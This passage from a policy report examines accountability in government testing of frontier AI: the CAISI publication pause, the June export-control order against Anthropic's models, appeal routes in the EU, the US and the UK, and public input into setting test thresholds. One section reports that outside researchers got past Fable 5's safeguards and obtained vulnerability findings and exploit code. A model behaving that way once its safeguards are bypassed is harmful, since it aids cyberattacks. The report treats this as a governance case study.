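The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the standards agency, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

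The proposal would give the NSA a technically competent critic without making the benchmark public, but it does less to make that critic independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors the suggested centres, and the NSA is part of that department. One of the centres, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, does much of its work for the NSA. That centre could probably tell the agency that a question is faulty, but it would be a poor choice to hear an appeal against the agency. A centre sponsored by another department, such as Energy, would be better suited to hear appeals.

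### The limits on CAISI's publications

Until June 2026, outsiders could at least read what the American testing centre, then called CAISI, published about the models it tested. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the story relied on unnamed sources, who linked the pause to worries that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and expected the centre to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman spoke only of a "whole-of-government effort".

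Later events partly support the report. The centre still published some work in July, including its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. By November the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models.

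Members of both parties objected. Budd asked the White House in June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because researchers and businesses use its findings to avoid insecure models. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific reasons for the block and for the departure of two directors, one of whom had served four days. These letters are accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone has to answer them. A single member of Congress can ask questions, but forcing a reply usually takes a committee with subpoena power.

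### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model with two levels of safeguards, and only selected partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used another power to require a licence before any foreign national could have access to either. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

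The evidence came from a small outside group of researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the rival accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

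Anthropic described the same finding as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company then gave the tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that all the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit.

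That is the right comparison, because withdrawing Fable does little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, so another team needed to repeat the test. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The public heard this verdict from Anthropic, while CAISI's own reports were restricted.

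Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had just learned of a gap in the safeguards around a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and three days after the model's release nobody could be sure how large the gap was. But they did not state how weak their evidence was or when the measure would end, as officials who act on weak evidence should.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules let the Commerce Department "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public. According to S&P Global, the head of the department's export control bureau said that these letters don't need the formal sign-off from other departments that ordinary licences do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on technologies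 essential to national security, and a rule about sales that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries. The order went much further than that rule, since it covered foreigners from every country.

The central legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software did not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user receives only the model's replies, never the model itself. The government could respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough replies. Rozenshtein found the order's legal framework plausible on its face but thought it unclear whether remote use counts as an export.

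A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). Such a claim is difficult because the main export control statute exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review.

The dispute ended by negotiation a week later. On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government staff for joint work, computing power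 and earlier access to future models. The settlement doesn't show who was right about the original test, because no neutral body ruled on it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order the mandatory regime that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, with even less process. The episode also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed with the request, but any company asked to cooperate after 12 June knew what had happened to Anthropic.

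A separate case shows what a court can do when it reaches the merits. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, a federal judge found these actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The government had to submit the records that justified its actions, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This requirement is the duty to explain that Bovens describes. But the ruling came about six months after the ban, whereas the June order lasted only 18 days.

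### Routes of challenge in the EU

The EU AI Act gives developers more formal rights. A general-purpose model automatically falls under the rules on systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but its provider can argue under Article 52 that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark scores. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation, but only after six months and only for new reasons. If the Commission misread a benchmark when it made the designation, that mistake doesn't count as a new reason, so the provider has to challenge it in court.

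When the Commission wants to evaluate a model under Article 92, its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Under Article 93, it can then demand safeguards or restrict the model. Article 94 applies procedural rights from EU product law, so the Commission must give its exact grounds and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency, it can act first but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, it must also share its preliminary findings with the provider.

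None of these articles expressly lets a provider see the questions its model failed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. A dispute over a secret test would therefore probably depend on how much the Commission can withhold without making the right to respond worthless. If the Commission reveals only that a model scored 71% on a chemistry test, the provider has nothing specific to answer.

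Article 89 gives other companies a narrower right. A firm that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the provider has broken the rules. For instance, a company that sells medical software might notice that the model its product uses answers dangerous questions. The article doesn't guarantee a decision on the complaint, and a small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't replace.

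A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within two months. Judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made a clear error. Since *Tetra Laval* (2005), they have also checked whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and capable of supporting its conclusions. A provider could use that standard to raise most of the objections to a test's validity. The court can also change the amount of a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

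### Routes of challenge in the United States and Britain

The American law that best fits a mistaken test report is the Information Quality Act of 2000, which requires federal agencies to let affected people seek corrections to information the agencies have published. For example, CAISI published its "CCP alignment score" under the heading of censorship. An American company that runs a Chinese model for its customers could ask NIST to change that label if it believes the score does not measure censorship. Under guidance from 2019, agencies should answer within 120 days and have different people handle any appeal.

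The guidelines under the Act suit secret tests well. They call for important statistical results to be transparent enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce. If an agency can't release the data, they require it to apply especially rigorous checks and document them.

The Act has two serious weaknesses. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that it gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, so a court is unlikely to overturn an agency's rejection of a request. The Act also applies only to information that an agency gives the public. Since the testing centre stopped publishing its assessments, new ones cannot be challenged under the Act, although officials can still act on them.

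A supplier may have a stronger remedy if it loses a federal contract because of a bad score. According to NIST, the testing centre has agreed to support evaluations for government purchasing through USAi, a federal AI service. In an ordinary procurement, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which normally decides within 100 days. A protest filed promptly usually pauses the contract.

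The British government created UK AISI without an Act of Parliament. The institute can't order a company to withdraw a model, so a tribunal has no statutory decision to hear on appeal. A company harmed by one of its reports could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The company would have to apply promptly, and in any case within three months.

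An evaluator's lack of statutory power might not defeat a developer's claim that it was treated unfairly. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that inspectors investigating a company had to act fairly, even though they could only write a report, because the report could ruin people. This meant giving those they planned to criticise a chance to respond. The same reasoning would support showing a developer the main criticisms before publication. It would not get the developer a new test score, since judges rarely replace an expert body's scientific judgement with their own.

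Companies also have an informal remedy in Britain, because the institute depends on their cooperation for access to models. A developer that feels badly treated can cooperate less next time, while users of the model have no such leverage.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can achieve | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to reconsider a designation | The model's provider | An end to the extra duties | Six-month wait, new reasons only |
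| EU hearing and court review | Mainly the provider | Cancelling a restriction or changing a fine | The Commission may withhold secret questions |
| US correction request | Anyone a published report affects | A corrected report | Courts won't enforce it; nothing unpublished |
| US lawsuit | Someone whom the government's action has harmed | Cancelling an unlawful order | Slow; national security law limits review |
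| UK judicial review | Someone with a sufficient interest | A fairer procedure, or withdrawal of a report | Little scrutiny of the science |

### What a sound appeal would look like

These routes deal mostly with the law, but a developer that thinks a test is wrong needs someone to examine the test itself promptly. Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair decision include a chance to revise it but don't specify how an appeal should work.

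Suppose an agency restricts any model that completes at least 60% of 50 simulated break-ins, with five attempts allowed for each, and a model completes 33, or 66%. Its developer can appeal on grounds the agency published in advance: a task was faulty, the testers broke their own rules, someone involved had a conflict of interest, or the test doesn't fit the decision. The developer can't appeal merely because it dislikes the 60% threshold, which officials set after a public process. Otherwise, every developer whose model was restricted would reopen the debate over the threshold.

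The developer has ten working days to appeal. It receives complete logs of what its own model did, but not the rest of the files, because the tasks are held out. It picks a specialist from a list of people with security clearance, and the specialist reads all the files in a secure room and advises the developer without revealing the tasks.

The specialist finds that in four of the completed break-ins, someone had left the password in an open file. Removing those tasks leaves 29 successes out of 46, or 63%. The specialist also finds from the logs that three of the remaining successes came after the fifth attempt. Counting those three as failures lowers the score to 26 out of 46, or 57%, which is below the mark.

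Lifting the restriction at this point would be a mistake, because the developer looked only for errors that had raised the score. A second team, which neither wrote nor ran the original test, checks all the tasks and finds that the target computer crashed during two of the model's failures. It removes these as well, leaving 26 successes in 44 attempts. It then gives the model 56 new break-ins of the same kind, and the model completes 35. The combined score is 61 out of 100, so the restriction stays.

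The developer has lost, but it has a much better reason to accept the result. The agency has learned that its test had at least six faulty tasks and that its staff did not follow the limit on attempts. It should check whether these problems affected earlier decisions about other models.

The agency also needs a rule for which restrictions apply during an appeal. Suspending them all would let a dangerous model spread, perhaps irreversibly if people can download it, but keeping them all in full could ruin a small company before anyone finds the mistake. A sensible compromise is to narrow the restrictions as far as the danger allows, for example by blocking new customers while vetted hospitals keep their access. The Commerce Department did something like this for Mythos, but not until two weeks after it had forced both models offline.

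A deadline protects the developer from an agency that delays its ruling. If the agency hasn't ruled within, say, 30 days, the restriction could lapse unless a more senior official renews it with written reasons. When the contract is small and the model poses no danger, the agency could allow more time and keep the contract open.

### Who would challenge a reassuring result?

A developer has reason to contest a result that overstates its model's danger, but not one that understates it. If the agency had wrongly scored the model in the example at 55%, the developer would have accepted the score and released the model. People the model later harmed might never learn that it had been tested. A right of appeal can therefore make an agency's decisions less safe, even if it makes them fairer to developers.

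Suppose one model is slightly too dangerous and another is slightly below the mark, and a single test misjudges each of them 30% of the time. Every developer that fails appeals. If the retest is equally long and its errors are independent of the first test's, the rules have these effects:

| Rule | Chance of restricting the acceptable model | Chance of clearing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
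| No appeal | 30% | 30% |
| Developer that fails gets a retest and needs to pass only once | 9% | 51% |
| Developer that fails gets a retest, and the agency averages the scores | 16% | 37% |
| Agency retests both models, whatever their first result, and averages the scores | 23% | 23% |

If a developer can pass on the second try, the dangerous model is more likely than not to pass. Averaging the two scores helps, but the appeal still favours developers, because a dangerous model that passes the first time is never retested. Only retesting models on both sides of the pass mark reduces both the chance of passing a dangerous model and the chance of failing a safe one. This costs more, so an agency could reserve it for scores close to the mark, where a second test is most likely to change the decision.

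A few outsiders have reasons to challenge a reassuring result. Amazon's researchers challenged Fable's after Anthropic, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. But Amazon had contacts with senior officials that a university team would lack, and nobody had published a standard for judging its finding. In the EU, Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, which is the closest thing to an appeal on the public's behalf. But the panel can't easily question a clearance it doesn't know about. In the US, under Executive Order 14409, the public doesn't learn when a model scores just below the threshold.

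An agency could give one official the job of arguing that its clearances are wrong. The official would need access to the secret tests, the power to order a retest, and a manager outside the team that ran the original test. The agency could also reopen a clearance automatically when someone uses the model in a serious attack. If anyone can download the model, the agency could not withdraw it by then, so the official would have to challenge the clearance before release.

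## How the public can take part

An appeal helps people only after an agency has chosen a test and acted on it. The public could also take part earlier, while officials are deciding what to test and how strict to be.

Suppose a regional health service wants a chatbot that tells people who fall ill at night whether to go to hospital or wait until morning. Somebody has to make four decisions about the test:

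| Decision | Example | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks matter | Whether to test only for missed emergencies, or also for worse advice to people with poor English | The public and its elected representatives |
| What counts as harm | Whether sending a healthy person to a six-hour queue is a serious error | People who would live with the errors |
| Where the pass mark lies | How many missed emergencies are too many | The public for the tolerable errors, specialists for the calculation |
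| How to word the questions | Whether a caller would say "chest pain" or "a funny tight feeling" | Specialists, with help from people like the callers |

A cardiologist knows which symptoms suggest a heart attack, but medical training doesn't settle how many people should spend a night in a waiting room unnecessarily so that one heart attack is caught in time. *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, similarly distinguishes between input from the public, from subject experts and from particular regions.

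The public may overlook unfamiliar dangers. For example, few residents would worry that a stranger could trick the chatbot into revealing medical records. Specialists should therefore be able to add risks to the list, but they should have to give public reasons before removing one that residents raised. Who should write the test questions also depends on the subject. Only chemists can write good questions about nerve agents. For a night helpline, a former caller may write more realistic questions than a doctor.

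Ministers represent the public and should keep the final decision. But few ministers ever look at a scoring rule, and scoring rules don't decide elections, so a minister who wants to know what people would accept has to ask them.

### Whom Singapore heard from

IMDA, Singapore's regulator, consulted for four weeks in 2025 on its Starter Kit for testing chatbots and similar products. It accepted comments by email until 25 June, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Anyone could write in, but the announcement that PR Newswire carried asked for views from the industry, and IMDA describes the result of its "public consultation" as feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA also held workshops with industry and drew on a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using AI.

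The kit's acknowledgements cover everyone who helped through the consultation, the pilot or related programmes. They list 66 organisations under "Industry", 24 people who contributed in a personal capacity, and 10 government and research bodies. They have no heading for consumer groups, trade unions or charities. The closest to such a group is CheckMateSG, a volunteer fact-checking service listed under "Industry". Some of the 24 individuals may have written as ordinary users, but the list doesn't identify anyone as speaking for the job applicants or patients affected by such products.

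The text did change in a way that matters to those people. The draft covered four risks, and the final version added a fifth, bias in decision making. It isn't clear that the consultation caused this, because the pilot had already tested hiring software for bias and may have been the source of the idea.

### What happened to comments on NIST's drafts

In January 2026, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks and allowed 60 days for comments. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited "all stakeholders" to respond, including evaluators, business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders cannot count them or compare them with the eventual guidance. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

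Some respondents published their own comments. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups jointly sent NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had followed the draft in a real evaluation of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the highest-stakes choice came at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. A team that never set out to look for discrimination could miss it even if it followed every later step perfectly.

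The groups asked NIST to make two checks explicit for high-stakes uses. The first is whether identical requests get different answers when they come from people of different races or other protected groups. The second is whether rules that look neutral produce worse outcomes for one group. The groups also wanted advice on what to do when a test finds harm. Part of the letter is purely technical, which suggests that a group representing the public can contribute more than values. NFHA's staff found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed, and warned that an evaluation stops working if the supplier withdraws the AI model that does the grading.

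Computer scientists at Princeton commented on the same part of the draft in *NIST benchmark reliability*, urging NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. Both requests are sensible, but a test with a fixed budget can't measure everything. Choosing between more checks for discrimination or for reliability means deciding which risks matter, and that isn't a technical decision.

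The effect of public comments is easier to trace in an earlier NIST document, its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The first draft came out in July 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded. The Software & Information Industry Association objected that the draft treated all such models alike. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, also sent detailed comments. In January 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft with changes to suit developers of open models. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) says the new text also includes some of the nonprofit's requests, such as more detail on timelines.

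Comments can therefore change a draft, although each of these groups has a reason to exaggerate its influence and several may have asked for the same thing. All of them had staff who could read a long technical document and respond on time.

Companies also ask for different things than groups like NFHA do. SIIA wanted NIST to label some practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists, and another industry group, TechNet, praised NIST's outline for a testing standard because it left companies flexibility. The civil rights groups repeatedly asked NIST to "require" things, which voluntary guidance can't do. An agency that hears mostly from companies will learn a lot about whether a test is practical, but much less about whether it measures the right harm. It should report industry and civil rights responses separately, and it shouldn't call the industry responses public consultation.

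NIST's rules on publishing comments vary by document. Submissions on its "zero drafts" of standards become part of the public record, according to NIST. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general framework on which comments closed in October 2026, says only that NIST "may release" them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is still open, until 22 February 2027, for comments on how to measure uplift.

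### Tests that communities write

In written consultations, people respond to a text that officials have already drafted. Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India, involves the public earlier. CIP built it with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language data. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* argues that laboratories in San Francisco, working mainly from English data, miss errors that local speakers notice at once.

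*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which civil society organisations and community members help decide what to evaluate, how to build the questions and how to score the answers. They therefore influence three of the four decisions, all except the pass mark. Software then runs the test, so the communities don't have to grade every new model by hand.

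CIP also runs Weval, a platform where outside groups can build their own evaluations. One group, SimPPL, used it to test models on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed (CIP, *Democracy and AI*). The review protects against medical mistakes, but it also means the test reflects professional judgement as well as what mothers want to know. Neither project appears to have become an official test.

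IMDA, a Singapore government body, organised a similar exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to IMDA, they asked more than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to draw cultural stereotypes out of four models, in English and regional languages. One of the models was SEA-LION, which Singapore's national AI programme develops. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* quotes a spokesman for the programme as saying that its developers were studying the findings to improve the model. The exercise thus helped a publicly funded developer find faults, but it couldn't show how often ordinary users meet such stereotypes, because the participants were trying to provoke them.

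### Panels, and raters who disagree

A citizens' panel brings together people chosen by lottery, gives them time and evidence, and asks for recommendations. In 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. Their report advised the government on the EU's priorities but set no test or threshold.

Taiwan came closer to turning deliberation into rules. In March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online in small groups to discuss AI and false information. That summer, Taiwan passed a law that requires online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, a measure the participants had supported. The government was already under pressure over scam advertisements, so it may have acted anyway. A cheaper option for governments is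 to submit questions to Global Dialogues, CIP's recurring survey of public views on AI.

Panels produce one agreed answer, which can hide disagreement about what counts as harm. Researchers led by Lora Aroyo at Google collected evidence of such disagreement in the DICES dataset (2023). In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In another, raters in the United States and India gave about 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. DICES keeps every rating along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, whereas most safety tests use a handful of raters and keep only the majority view. A later Google dataset, DIVE (2025), applied the approach to images made from 1,000 prompts and found significant differences between demographic groups in what people saw as harmful.

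A majority vote can erase such a difference. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a religious minority, and 24 of the 30 raters from that minority call it harmful, but only 14 of the other 70 do. The test records the joke as safe because only 38 of the 100 raters object. An agency could at least publish results by group and ask a panel which disagreements should count as failures.

### From a panel's answer to a pass mark

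To choose the chatbot's pass mark, the health service picks 40 residents by lottery, pays them for two weekends, and lets them question emergency doctors, a supplier, and a family whose father stayed at home during a heart attack because a helpline told him to. The nurses on the current telephone line wrongly reassure 2% of callers who need urgent care. The residents decide to accept a chatbot that does as well as the nurses, but not one that wrongly reassures 6% of these callers.

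The residents also have to say how often they would tolerate the test making each kind of mistake. They accept a 10% chance of rejecting a chatbot that is as good as the nurses (a false alarm), but only a 5% chance of approving the bad one (a missed danger).

The specialists first try a test with 100 urgent cases, and find that no pass mark satisfies both limits:

| Test | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed danger |
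|---|---|---|
| The residents' limits | 10% | 5% |
| 100 cases, at most 2 errors | 32% | 6% |
| 100 cases, at most 3 errors | 14% | 14% |
| 250 cases, at most 8 errors | 7% | 3% |

Changing the pass mark can't solve this, so they go back to the residents and explain that the health service must either tolerate more mistakes or pay doctors to write another 150 cases. The residents recommend paying for the cases, and the minister agrees. The pass mark becomes 242 correct answers out of 250, or 96.8%. The residents made the moral judgment behind this figure and left the calculation to the statisticians. The calculation assumes that the cases resemble real calls and that errors on them are independent, and the specialists have to check both assumptions.

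One resident notices that a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital, so the residents add a limit on how many healthy callers it can send there.

The specialists could still steer the outcome through their wording, since "94% safe" sounds better than "six in every hundred sent back to bed". The service can reduce this risk by giving residents both wordings and letting them choose some of the experts they hear.

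### Whether panels are worth the trouble

Forty people can't represent a whole region. A lottery of that size has about a 45% chance of selecting nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and people who have small children or work nights are more likely to decline. Paying participants and reserving places for groups at particular risk helps. The service could also consult those groups separately, as Samiksha's organisers did. A panel of 40 can't measure public opinion accurately, but the usual alternative is a consultation that includes hardly any of the people affected.

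Secrecy is a harder problem, because officials can't show questions about nerve agents to people chosen by lottery. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes a public set of tests alongside the classified ones. Taylor, who helped set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, points out that NIST publishes the encryption methods that protect federal systems, and that this openness is why people trust them. The comparison supports publishing a test's methods but not its questions. Published encryption methods stay secure because each user keeps a secret key, and a held-out test likewise depends on keeping its questions secret.

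A public panel can decide how cautious the government should be without seeing the questions on a secret test. Its members can say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and specialists with security clearance can then work out which score should trigger action, if the evidence allows it.

Consultation also takes time, and developers may release a new model before a panel has finished. But an agency can apply one panel's answer to many models, because people's views on how many missed emergencies are tolerable probably change much more slowly than the test questions, which go out of date quickly. In urgent cases, officials can set a temporary pass mark and have a panel review it afterwards.

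Consulting the public late saves no time if officials can no longer use the answers. In July 2026, the international network of government testing institutes met companies and civil society groups in Seoul as it was completing its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Any group that first saw the text at that meeting had little chance of changing it.

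Finally, officials may listen to the public and change nothing. They are entitled to reject advice, and sometimes they should, such as when a panel asks for a test that would exclude every chatbot and leave callers with no help at night. Before the panel meets, the minister can promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and give reasons for every refusal. The panel's members can then return to question the minister in public about the answers. NIST could do much the same for written comments by publishing them with its response to each request.
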